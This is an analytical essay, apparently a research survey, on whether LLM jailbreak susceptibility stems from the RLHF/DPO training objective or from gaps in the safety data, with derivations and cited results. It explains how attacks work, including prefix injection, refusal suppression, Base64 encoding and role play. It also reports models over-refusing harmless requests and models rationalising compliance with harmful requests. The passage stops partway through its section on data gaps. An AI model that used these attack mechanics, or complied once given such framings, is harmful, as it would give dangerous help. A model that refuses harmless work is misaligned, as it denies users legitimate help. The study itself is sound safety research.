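# Is Jailbreak Susceptibility a Property of the Training Objective or of the Data?

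## Safety training, jailbreaks, and how to separate the objective from the data

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the models they release to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. Users began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media soon after OpenAI launched it in 2022, and researchers have argued ever since about why models are vulnerable to them.

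Much of the argument is about two possible causes of jailbreak susceptibility, the training objective and the safety data. The training objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises, including its penalties, weights and constraints. The safety data are the prompts and responses from which a model learns what to refuse and what to answer. A developer who blames the objective will rewrite the loss function, while one who blames the data will keep it and collect more kinds of examples.

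### How a model learns to refuse

Pretraining comes first. The model works through a huge corpus of text, and training adjusts its parameters to make each next token more probable. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write the loss as

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $D$ is the corpus, $|D|$ the number of texts in it, $x$ one of those texts with tokens $x_1$ to $x_T$, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The term $\pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$ is the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The formula does not account for what a user wants, a gap that Chaudhari and colleagues call objective mismatch. This mismatch appears even in harmless cases. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a pretrained model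 that responds to a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next, and has the model imitate given responses. For safety, developers pair a harmful prompt $x$ with a refusal $y$. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, give the loss for this case, which in the present notation is

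$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_S}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_{t+1}\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_t)$$

where $D_S$ is the set of prompt–refusal pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over them. This is the pretraining loss again, counted over the response only. So a model can start refusing without any new objective. New text is enough.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does bring in a new objective. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. A second network, the reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, learns to score responses so that the scores match those choices:

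$$L_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_P}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

$D_P$ is the set of comparisons and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then changes the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

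In this formula $D$ is a set of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model as SFT left it. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is zero when the two agree, and it grows fast when $P$ puts weight on responses that $Q$ makes very unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the penalty holds the model near the reference, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further away to increase reward. The penalty also helps keep the model's responses similar to those the annotators compared, which are the only kind the reward model scores accurately.

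Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the best solution of the RLHF objective has a known form, $\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. Putting the result into the reward model's loss yields direct preference optimisation (DPO):

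$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_P}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Here $s_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which measures how much more probable a response is under the model being trained than under the reference model, on a log scale.

For a harmful prompt, $y_w$ is the refusal and $y_l$ is the harmful answer. For a harmless prompt that looks dangerous, $y_w$ is the helpful answer.

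Lambert's textbook, which runs to November 2026, describes recent recipes in which developers fine-tune one shared model, train several specialists from it with extensive reinforcement learning, and distil the specialists into a single final model. A model trained this way has passed through several objectives and many datasets, which is one reason its failures are hard to trace to any one of them.

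### Counting successful attacks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, set out the definitions that much later work follows. The attacker wants an answer to a prompt $P$ that the model would refuse, and submits a modified prompt $P'$ instead. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original $P$, fails if the model refuses $P'$, and is classed as unclear otherwise. The attacker may be adaptive, choosing $P'$ after seeing how the model responded to other versions.

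The usual summary number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. It counts requests rather than attempts, so allowing more attempts per request can raise it. If a request succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With a 1% chance per try, 392 tries give an ASR of about 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used 392 in *Comparison requires valid measurement* because an earlier study had compared the best of 392 responses under its own attack (ASR 0.89) with a single response under a rival attack (0.31). They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, 50 times each with highly random sampling. The ASR was 0.83 without any jailbreak, though some of those requests were barely harmful, such as one for tips on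 using adult dating apps.

Somebody also has to decide whether each response is harmful, and with thousands of responses that somebody is nearly always another model, known as a judge. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the ASR that a judge reports will on average be

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues work through two systems that are equally safe, both with $\alpha=0.5$, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. One system gets an ASR of 0.46 and the other 0.60. All it takes is a judge with a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system's outputs, and of 0.90 and 0.30 on the second's.

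In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) checked four judges against human labels on 596 responses. The HarmBench classifier, which was built for this task, caught 97% of the harmful responses, and 84% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) found that the same classifier and others performed close to chance when judging responses from attacked models. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the easy refusals and leaves the hard cases.

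Changing the training objective can alter the style of a model's answers, and with it the judge's error rates, without making the answers more or less harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* mentions circuit breakers, a defence that trains models to produce garbled text in response to unsafe content, and warns that judges may do even worse on such output. A five-point gap between two training methods is weak evidence unless researchers have checked the judge on outputs from both.

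A model that refuses everything also has a low ASR. Over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests, is the usual side effect of stricter safety training. In 2023, early chat models would decline to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Lambert attributes this to the training method acting together with the developers' guidelines for curating data, with system prompts also playing a part. He thinks the popular explanation, "too much RLHF", is inaccurate. The accepted remedy, on his account, is to change the training data. This is a practitioner's judgement about over-refusal, not the result of a controlled experiment, but it implicates both the training method and the data.

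### Where the line blurs

The objective and the data are easy to separate in principle. The objective includes the form of the penalty, the weights on its terms, the constraints and the KL term, while the data include the prompts, responses and labels. A coverage gap, meaning a kind of input that the model can handle but its safety data do not represent, is therefore a fault in the data.

Weights are the first thing to upset this. Training loss is an average over examples, so take a set of 10,000 with 100 safety examples in it, and triple the weight on those 100:

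$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\left(\sum_{i\in\text{other}}\ell_i(\theta)+3\sum_{i\in\text{safety}}\ell_i(\theta)\right)$$

with $\ell_i$ the loss on example $i$. Now leave the weights alone and include each safety example three times. The sum in the brackets is identical. Only the divisor changes, from 10,000 to 10,200, which shrinks every gradient by the same 2% and leaves the minimum in the same place. One engineer reports a new objective, the other a new dataset, and they have made the same change.

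Resampling the data and reweighting the examples change the loss in the same way, but they can behave differently because training uses small random batches. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that both methods give the same gradient on average but with different variance. In its toy problem, a group makes up 60% of the population but 10% of the sample, so each of its examples needs a weight of 6. These rare, heavily weighted examples caused sudden large steps that pushed the reweighted run out of the better of two minima and into the worse one, while the resampled run stayed in the better one.

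The effect of weighting examples in the loss can fade over long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights mattered early on, but after enough passes through the data, models with very different weights made much the same predictions. Removing examples of one class did shift the predictions, and weights could not undo the shift. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of the effect. A network large enough to fit every example doesn't have to trade off errors on some examples against errors on others, so its predictions depend on which examples are in the data rather than on their weights. By that reasoning, the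 effect of extra copies should fade as well, and only different examples should have a lasting effect. Safety fine-tuning may stop well before this point, though. With the language model BERT, Byrd and Lipton needed over 100 passes before predictions under the more extreme weights settled, compared with the three or four passes usually used for fine-tuning.

In RLHF, the objective also helps determine the training data. The responses $y$ are sampled from $\pi_\theta$, the model being trained, so the model generates its own training examples. Lowering $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model, so the reward model scores responses that would not have appeared with a higher $\beta$. DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, but its objective still affects how much each one counts. Rafailov and colleagues show that its gradient gives the most weight to the pairs that the current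 model ranks most wrongly.

The objective also determines how much the data must cover. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover the responses of every policy it might learn. Online RLHF needs coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, because it measures that divergence on the model's own samples and can control it. So whether a dataset has enough coverage may depend on the loss. However, the theorem only concerns unseen responses to familiar prompts, and a jailbreak is very often an unfamiliar prompt.

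### What weights cannot reach

If the safety data contain no examples of some kind of input, such as requests in a rare language, reweighting the data cannot add any. The standard correction for a mismatch between training and use weights each example by $q(x)/p(x)$, its probability in use divided by its probability in the training data, but where $p(x)=0$ there are no examples to weight. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, distinguish four cases. Ordinary weighting works in the two where the training inputs match or contain the test inputs, and fails in the two where some test inputs lie outside the training inputs. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives a medical example: if the data include no women, reweighting the men cannot correct for that.

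Safety training can still improve a model's behaviour on kinds of input missing from the data, because networks generalise. A model that has learned to refuse in English will often refuse in French, and heavier weights on the English examples might even strengthen that effect. But the loss contains no term for the missing inputs, so a failure to generalise to them does not increase the loss.

Other changes to the objective can go where weights cannot. The HyPO method of Song and colleagues computes its KL penalty on fresh, unlabelled responses from the model, none of which need appear in the preference data. A worst-case objective goes further and searches for trouble:

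$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_S}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell(\theta;\,x,\delta,y)\Big]$$

For each harmful prompt $x$ with refusal $y$, the inner step searches a set $\Delta$ of alterations for the one that does the most damage to the current model, and the outer step trains the model to refuse anyway. Lyu and colleagues outline a version in which the alterations are half-finished responses that have begun to turn harmful. The training then covers situations that nobody wrote into the dataset. But someone still has to choose $\Delta$, and that choice is a decision about coverage even though it is part of the loss. For example, a search restricted to altered English prompts will never include the rare language.

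### A test by intervention

Arguing over labels won't settle much, then. Experiments can do better. Take one pretrained model, two objectives and two sets of safety data, train all four combinations, and attack each. With invented figures, the ASRs might come out like this:

| | Narrow safety data | Broad safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 60% | 50% |
| Altered loss | 55% | 10% |

In the top row, broadening the data alone lowers the ASR by 10 points. In the first column, altering the loss alone lowers it by 5. If these effects were additive, making both changes would bring the ASR to 45%. It fell to 10% instead, and the additional 35-point drop is an interaction that can't be attributed to either factor alone. With results like these, there is no good answer to whether the objective or the data is mainly responsible. The answer would be clear if one factor had a large effect and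 the other had almost none.

Wei and colleagues proposed two hypotheses for why jailbreaks work, one based on the training objective and one on the data. The first is competing objectives, where a jailbreak sets helpfulness or fluent continuation against safety. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities cover situations that its safety training does not.

An experimenter can hold the whole dataset fixed with SFT or DPO, but only the prompts and the reward model with RLHF, because the responses change with the loss. Lambert notes that training methods differ in how far they move a model from its reference, measured by KL divergence, so one loss may look safer only because it moved the model more. Each of the four cells also needs an over-refusal rate beside its ASR, because the model with the lowest ASR may be refusing harmless requests too.

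Jailbreak susceptibility may also have causes other than the choice of objective or data. Lyu and colleagues argue that next-token generation contributes to it, because a model that has started a harmful answer tends to continue. They derive this for both SFT and DPO. If they are right, swapping one loss for the other on fixed data could leave the ASR unchanged, and a reader could wrongly blame the data.

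Attackers also adapt. A model trained on last year's jailbreaks may resist those but not new ones, so a fair comparison has to run a new search for attacks against each of the four models, with the same number of attempts for each. Persistence still matters, because a model that fails on one in a thousand independent attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand attempts.

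## The case that the training objective is at fault

Developers train chat models to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. Wei and colleagues base their hypothesis of competing objectives on this conflict. On their account, an attacker writes a prompt that makes the model choose between a harmful answer and a reply that its other training made very unlikely.

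In prefix injection, the attacker asks the model to open its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. According to Wei and colleagues, the model complies because the request is harmless and training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. After that opening, a refusal is unlikely because text that starts with enthusiastic agreement seldom turns into a refusal in the pretraining corpus. In refusal suppression, the attacker sets style rules that exclude apologies, disclaimers and other usual wording of a refusal. Following these rules makes the tokens that open a refusal less likely, and once the model has begun an answer, pretraining makes it likely to continue.

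The root cause, they wrote, is likely the optimisation objective "rather than the dataset or model size". They pointed to the objective behind InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions before it built GPT-4. It is the RLHF objective with one term added:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

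The last term, with weight $\gamma$, encourages the model to keep predicting pretraining text $D_{\text{pre}}$ well. Two of the three terms therefore pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour, and safety enters only through the reward. More data or a bigger model would leave all three terms in place. Wei and colleagues concluded that a full solution might have to incorporate human values from pretraining onwards. However, they attributed the success of encoded inputs to gaps in the safety data rather than to the objective.

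The evidence comes from 2023 models. Prefix injection got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 22% of prompts, but on only 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the agreeable phrase. Refusal suppression succeeded on 25%, and on none when its rules were inverted. There were only 32 prompts, so the counts were 7 against 2 and 8 against 0. If both prompts that worked with the greeting also worked with the agreeable phrase, only five outcomes changed, all in the same direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, that would happen one time in 16. The refusal suppression result is firmer, since all eight changes would go the same way only one time in 128. On Anthropic's Claude v1.3, prefix injection failed on all 32 prompts, while refusal suppression worked on five.

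These comparisons show that the wording of the attack matters, but not which term of the loss makes it matter. Wei and colleagues had no access to either model's weights or training data, and claimed only "indirect confirmation". The hypothesis is still in use. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) offers a theory of how changes to a harmful prompt travel through a network, and presents it partly as an explanation of competing-objectives attacks.

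### What the KL penalty does to a refusal

The idea of competing objectives becomes more exact with the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the same formula from which DPO starts. To derive it, take a single prompt $x$. The KL divergence is an average of log ratios, so the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

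The reward can go inside the logarithm, because $r=\beta\log\exp(r/\beta)$:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its sum over all responses, $Z(x)$, makes it one. Call that distribution $\pi^*$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z(x),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

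Training cannot change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version of this proof. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the result as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On this reading, safety training updates the reference model's distribution over responses, and a strong enough prior can outweigh the reward.

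Now compare a harmful answer with a refusal. Dividing one optimum by the other cancels $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{comply})}{\pi^*(\text{refuse})}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{comply})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})}\times\exp(-\Delta/\beta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap, meaning how much higher the refusal scores. Some invented numbers show how this works, treating these as the only two responses:

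| Reference odds of complying | Reward gap $\Delta$ | $\beta$ | Compliance after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 1000 to 1 | 5 | 1 | 87% |
| 1000 to 1 | 10 | 1 | 4% |
| 1000 to 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 4% |

In the first row, the user asks plainly and nearly always gets a refusal. In the second, the user uses a framing, such as an agreeable opening, after which the reference model would almost never refuse. The reward model scores the two responses exactly as before, but the trained model complies. This is an example of competing objectives. A developer can counter it by doubling the reward gap or halving $\beta$, which have the same effect here. But a framing that pushed the reference odds to a million to one would bring compliance back up to 98%.

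The example's formula gives the optimum only for prompts in the training set, because the loss has no term for any others. The arithmetic therefore applies most directly to framings that developers have already trained on, a limit that affects the whole position.

Korbak and colleagues also describe an objective without this weakness. For a hard ban, they multiply the reference probability by 1 for permitted responses and by 0 for forbidden ones, instead of by $\exp(r/\beta)$. A forbidden response then has zero probability, however likely it was under the reference model, so the form of the penalty does matter. But their example is a ban on curse words, which a simple list can define, and nobody has a list of every harmful answer to every possible prompt.

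### Moving the anchor

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, arrived at the KL term through a statistical argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable. They split a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and a query, meaning the words around it. The attacker can change the query but not the concept. Each concept has $n$ possible answers, and the model's output is a list of $n$ probabilities, one for each answer. A list is in the "harmful zone" if the probabilities of the harmful answers add up to at least $p$. The threshold $p$ should be small, because an attacker who can ask $1/p$ times can expect to get a harmful answer.

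The argument assumes that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, that safety training makes the harmful ones rarer without removing them, and that the attacker can shift the list by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. Under these assumptions, the chance that safety training produces a model open to jailbreaking on that concept is at least

$$1-\kappa\big(1-\Phi(a+\epsilon\sqrt{n-1})\big),\qquad a\approx\frac{|E_h|-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)p(1-p)}}$$

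Here $|E_h|$ is the number of harmful answers and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $\Phi(a)$ is roughly the share of all possible lists in the harmful zone. The factor $\kappa$ is the highest density of trained models in the part of the safe zone the attacker can't reach, relative to an even spread over all lists.

Suppose there are 1,001 answers, 101 of them harmful, and $p$ is 10%. Then $a=0$, and half of all lists are harmful even though only a tenth of the answers are. For an attacker with $\epsilon=0.1$, the lower bound on the probability that a jailbreak exists is about $1-0.0008\kappa$. If models are spread evenly, $\kappa=1$ and a jailbreak exists more than 99.9% of the time. But once $\kappa$ passes about 1,300, the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Safety training is meant to concentrate models in the safe region, so the "impossible" in the paper's title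 depends on safety training not concentrating them too much.

The theorem treats safety training as a black box and includes no loss function. In discussing it, Su and colleagues first point to the data, because people can write only so many safe responses, while the pretraining corpus contains a vast variety of harmful ones. That limit led them to turn to the objective. They argued that the KL penalty is "exactly the problem" because it leaves the trained model able to give every harmful answer that the reference model could give.

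Their remedy keeps the penalty and moves its anchor. For a harmful prompt $x$, the trained model is compared with the reference model's response to a safer version $x_s$, which is the same prompt with a reminder about ethical standards in front. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_s)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$$

In terms of the worked example, this lowers the reference odds of complying before the reward comes into play. The same substitution works in DPO, and Su and colleagues tested it there. They started from a publicly available fine-tuned model, had GPT-3.5 Turbo pick out the harmful prompts in a preference dataset, and measured the average ASR over ten kinds of attack plus the unmodified requests, on two standard sets of harmful requests:

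| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before DPO | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| Standard DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% |
| Moved anchor, best of four reminders | 37.0% | 20.9% |
| Moved anchor, worst of four reminders | 41.9% | 29.0% |
| Best reminder, applied to every prompt | 43.3% | 31.5% |

Changing the KL term with the best reminder, while keeping the same preference pairs, lowered the ASR by 5 points on one set and 7.5 on the other, though more than a third of HarmBench requests still got through. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary helpfulness, fell from 6.8 to 6.6. The worst reminder produced no gain. The last row matters most for the dispute. When Su and colleagues put the best reminder in front of harmless prompts too, the model did worse than under standard DPO. All four reminders worked less well when used on every prompt, although a fifth, which asked for a safe and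 helpful response, still lowered the HarmBench figure slightly, to 40.7%. The larger gains came only when GPT-3.5 Turbo had labelled which prompts were harmful, and those labels are extra information about the data.

### Behaviour that training weakens without removing

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a bound on how long a jailbreak has to be. They treat the model, before anyone prompts it, as a mixture of two text generators:

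$$P=w\,P_-+(1-w)\,P_+$$

$P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and safety training makes the weight $w$ small. A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. If a passage is far more typical of $P_-$ than of $P_+$, the model's next sentence will come mostly from $P_-$. Let $d$ be a lower bound on the average KL divergence between the two generators per sentence. Each sentence in the style of $P_-$ then multiplies the odds in its favour by about $e^d$, and some prompt of

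$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{w}+\log\frac{1}{\eta}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences brings the model's behaviour to within $\eta$ of the bad generator's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the length depends on the logarithm of $1/w$, making bad behaviour much rarer buys little. Take $\log(1/w)=20$, so that the bad generator has a weight of about two in a billion, with $d=5$ and $\eta=0.1$. Five sentences are enough. A fixed safety prompt in front of the conversation increases the required length in proportion to its own, and sampling $n$ responses and showing only the best one adds just $\log n$ to the bracket.

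The values of 20 and 5 are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for the Llama family. They also steered Llama 2 13B Chat into unwanted behaviour with a few sentences, about as many as the theory predicted. But they tested personality traits and opinions, such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration, not requests for dangerous help. Nobody can extract $P_-$ from a real model, so they substituted a separate copy fine-tuned to behave badly. The theorem also requires $P_-$ to keep behaving badly whatever the prompt, and each sentence to have a definite score for good or bad behaviour.

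The KL-penalised optimum gives a positive probability to every response that the reference model could produce, which fits the picture of behaviour that training weakens without removing. But supervised fine-tuning, which has no KL term, also leaves every response possible, because the final layer of a language model never outputs an exact zero. The bound holds for any method that leaves $w$ above zero, so it is not specific to RLHF. Wolf and colleagues found one hint against RLHF in particular. The estimated $d$ was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained one, which would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt. They leave this as an open conjecture.

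### Losses that stop early or aim at the average

More recent holders of the view criticise particular losses. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO is badly suited to teaching refusals. Its loss depends only on the margin between the refusal and the harmful answer, and the gradient from each pair carries the weight

$$\sigma\big(-\beta\,[s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)$$

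When $\beta$ times the margin reaches 5, this weight has fallen to 0.7%, and training on that pair has nearly stopped. The margin can also grow without the refusal becoming more likely. Suppose a refusal and a harmful answer each start at a probability of 30%, and training lowers them to 20% and 0.1%, respectively. The loss has improved even though the refusal is now less likely. Nearly 80% of the probability is now on responses outside the pair, some of which may be harmful.

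Zhao and colleagues replace this with one term that always makes the refusal more likely and another that makes the harmful answer less likely. They also train on prompts that already contain the start of a harmful answer, so their full method changes the data along with the loss. Their complaint about generalisation is partly about data too, since they describe safety datasets as small and often mostly English. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. It puts a fixed penalty on unsafe responses and reports better resistance to jailbreaks, but it also introduces a new model for judging what is unsafe, and it acknowledges that the trained models may not stay safe as jailbreaks evolve.

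The standard objective is more clearly at fault when an attacker can repeat a request. RLHF maximises the average reward of a response, but an attacker who draws $N$ responses keeps the one with the lowest reward. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) proves that the best policy against such an attacker still solves a KL-penalised problem, but with a transformed reward. In practice, the method scores each response by the share $u$ of the reference model's responses that it beats, then trains on $-e^{-10u}$. Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the tenth percentile raises this reward by 0.63, while moving from the ninetieth percentile to the top adds less than 0.0001, so training concentrates on the worst responses.

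On Anthropic's harmlessness data, this improved the worst-of-$N$ win rate by up to 5% over the best rival method. The win rate is how often the trained model's worst response beats the base model's worst, according to a judge model. It is not an ASR, and no attacker had altered the prompts. The result does show that the usual objective is the wrong one to optimize for repeated sampling, and more data would not correct that.

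### Is a wrong reward a fault in the data?

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, locate the fault in the reward itself. A reward is misspecified at a prompt if it scores the harmful answer $y^-$ above the harmless one $y^+$. Developers rarely publish their reward models, so Xie and colleagues work backwards from the trained model. By the logic of the KL optimum, $s_\theta(x,y)$, the log ratio between the trained and reference models, acts as an implicit reward. Their measure is the gap

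$$G(x)=s_\theta(x,y^+)-s_\theta(x,y^-)$$

Rearranging the definition gives an identity that holds for any fine-tuned model on any prompt, familiar or not:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}+G(x)$$

An attack that makes $y^-$ more likely than $y^+$ must lower one of the terms on the right. If it lowers the reference term, as in the worked example, the attack exploits the pull towards the reference model. If it lowers $G$, what the model learned in safety training has not carried over to the new prompt.

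In attacks on Vicuna-13B, an open chat model from 2023, the gap correctly ranked a successful attempt against a failed one 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the usual measure, the probability of a chosen harmful answer. Some of this accuracy comes from how $G$ is defined, since it includes the model's own preference between refusing and answering. Before the attacks, the gaps were positive on every model tested. Afterwards they clustered around zero, and nearly half were negative. That looks like safety training failing to carry over, though Xie and colleagues' attack searches for prompts with a low $G$ and was bound to find some. The exception was Llama 2 7B Chat, whose gaps all stayed positive even though the attack succeeded on 10.6% of test requests within ten tries. Those successes would be consistent with the pull of the reference model, although $G$ compares only one harmless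 answer with one harmful one.

Xie and colleagues attribute misspecified rewards to noisy human preference labels and to prompts "not covered in training data". Both are faults in the data, and this is the main objection to blaming the objective. The reward is part of the objective, but it is determined by annotators' choices, and it may be wrong on unfamiliar prompts only because nobody collected comparisons for similar ones. A defender can answer that no dataset will ever cover every framing, so an objective that depends on a correct reward for every prompt is badly designed. This is a strong reply, but the defender still has to identify an objective that does better with the same data.

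The KL term is the most specific possible cause, but none of this work shows that removing it alone would remove jailbreaks. Su and colleagues kept the term and changed its anchor. In their results, the model that had not yet had any KL-penalised preference training was the most vulnerable on average, though it had also seen less safety data. Developers also cannot simply delete the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising reward alone drives a model towards producing only its highest-scoring text, and other researchers have seen fluency and variety fall in practice. Deleting the term might not remove the pull towards the reference model either. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, and PPO, the algorithm commonly used for RLHF, has its own KL constraint at each step.

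Better data can also resolve conflicts between training goals. Yong and Bach (2025) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that training models to reason about mathematics or code, using only harmless examples, made them more willing to answer harmful requests. The models would invent an innocent purpose for the user and then comply. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning data during training was enough to keep them refusing.

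Wei and colleagues reported a similar repair and its limits in 2023. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack on the model failed, including one that worked on 75% of prompts against GPT-4. But Claude also refused a harmless request set in the same role play, and an attacker who could choose among 28 attacks still got harmful answers to all 32 prompts.

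## The case that gaps in the training data are at fault

Wei and colleagues based their second hypothesis, mismatched generalisation, on the fact that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. An attacker rewrites a harmful request in a form that the model can read but that is missing from the safety data, such as a code, a rare language or an unusual output format, and the model follows it like any other instruction. This hypothesis attributes the failure to gaps in the data rather than to a flaw in the loss.

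*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos et al., 2025) argues that preference data cannot feasibly cover everything in the pretraining text, so some regions will always lack safety examples. It also describes a milder fault, where the data include examples of a kind of harmful request but too few to teach a reliable refusal. However, refusals often carry over to regions without examples, and anyone who blames the data has to explain why they carry over to some inputs and not others.

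### Requests in code

In 2023, Wei and colleagues encoded their 32 harmful prompts in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits, and asked for the answers in the same encoding. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3%. The smaller model was not safer. On 91% of the prompts its response was unclear, mostly because it could not read the request. The ASR is the product of two rates:

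$$\text{ASR}=P(\text{clear response})\times P(\text{harmful answer}\mid\text{clear response})$$

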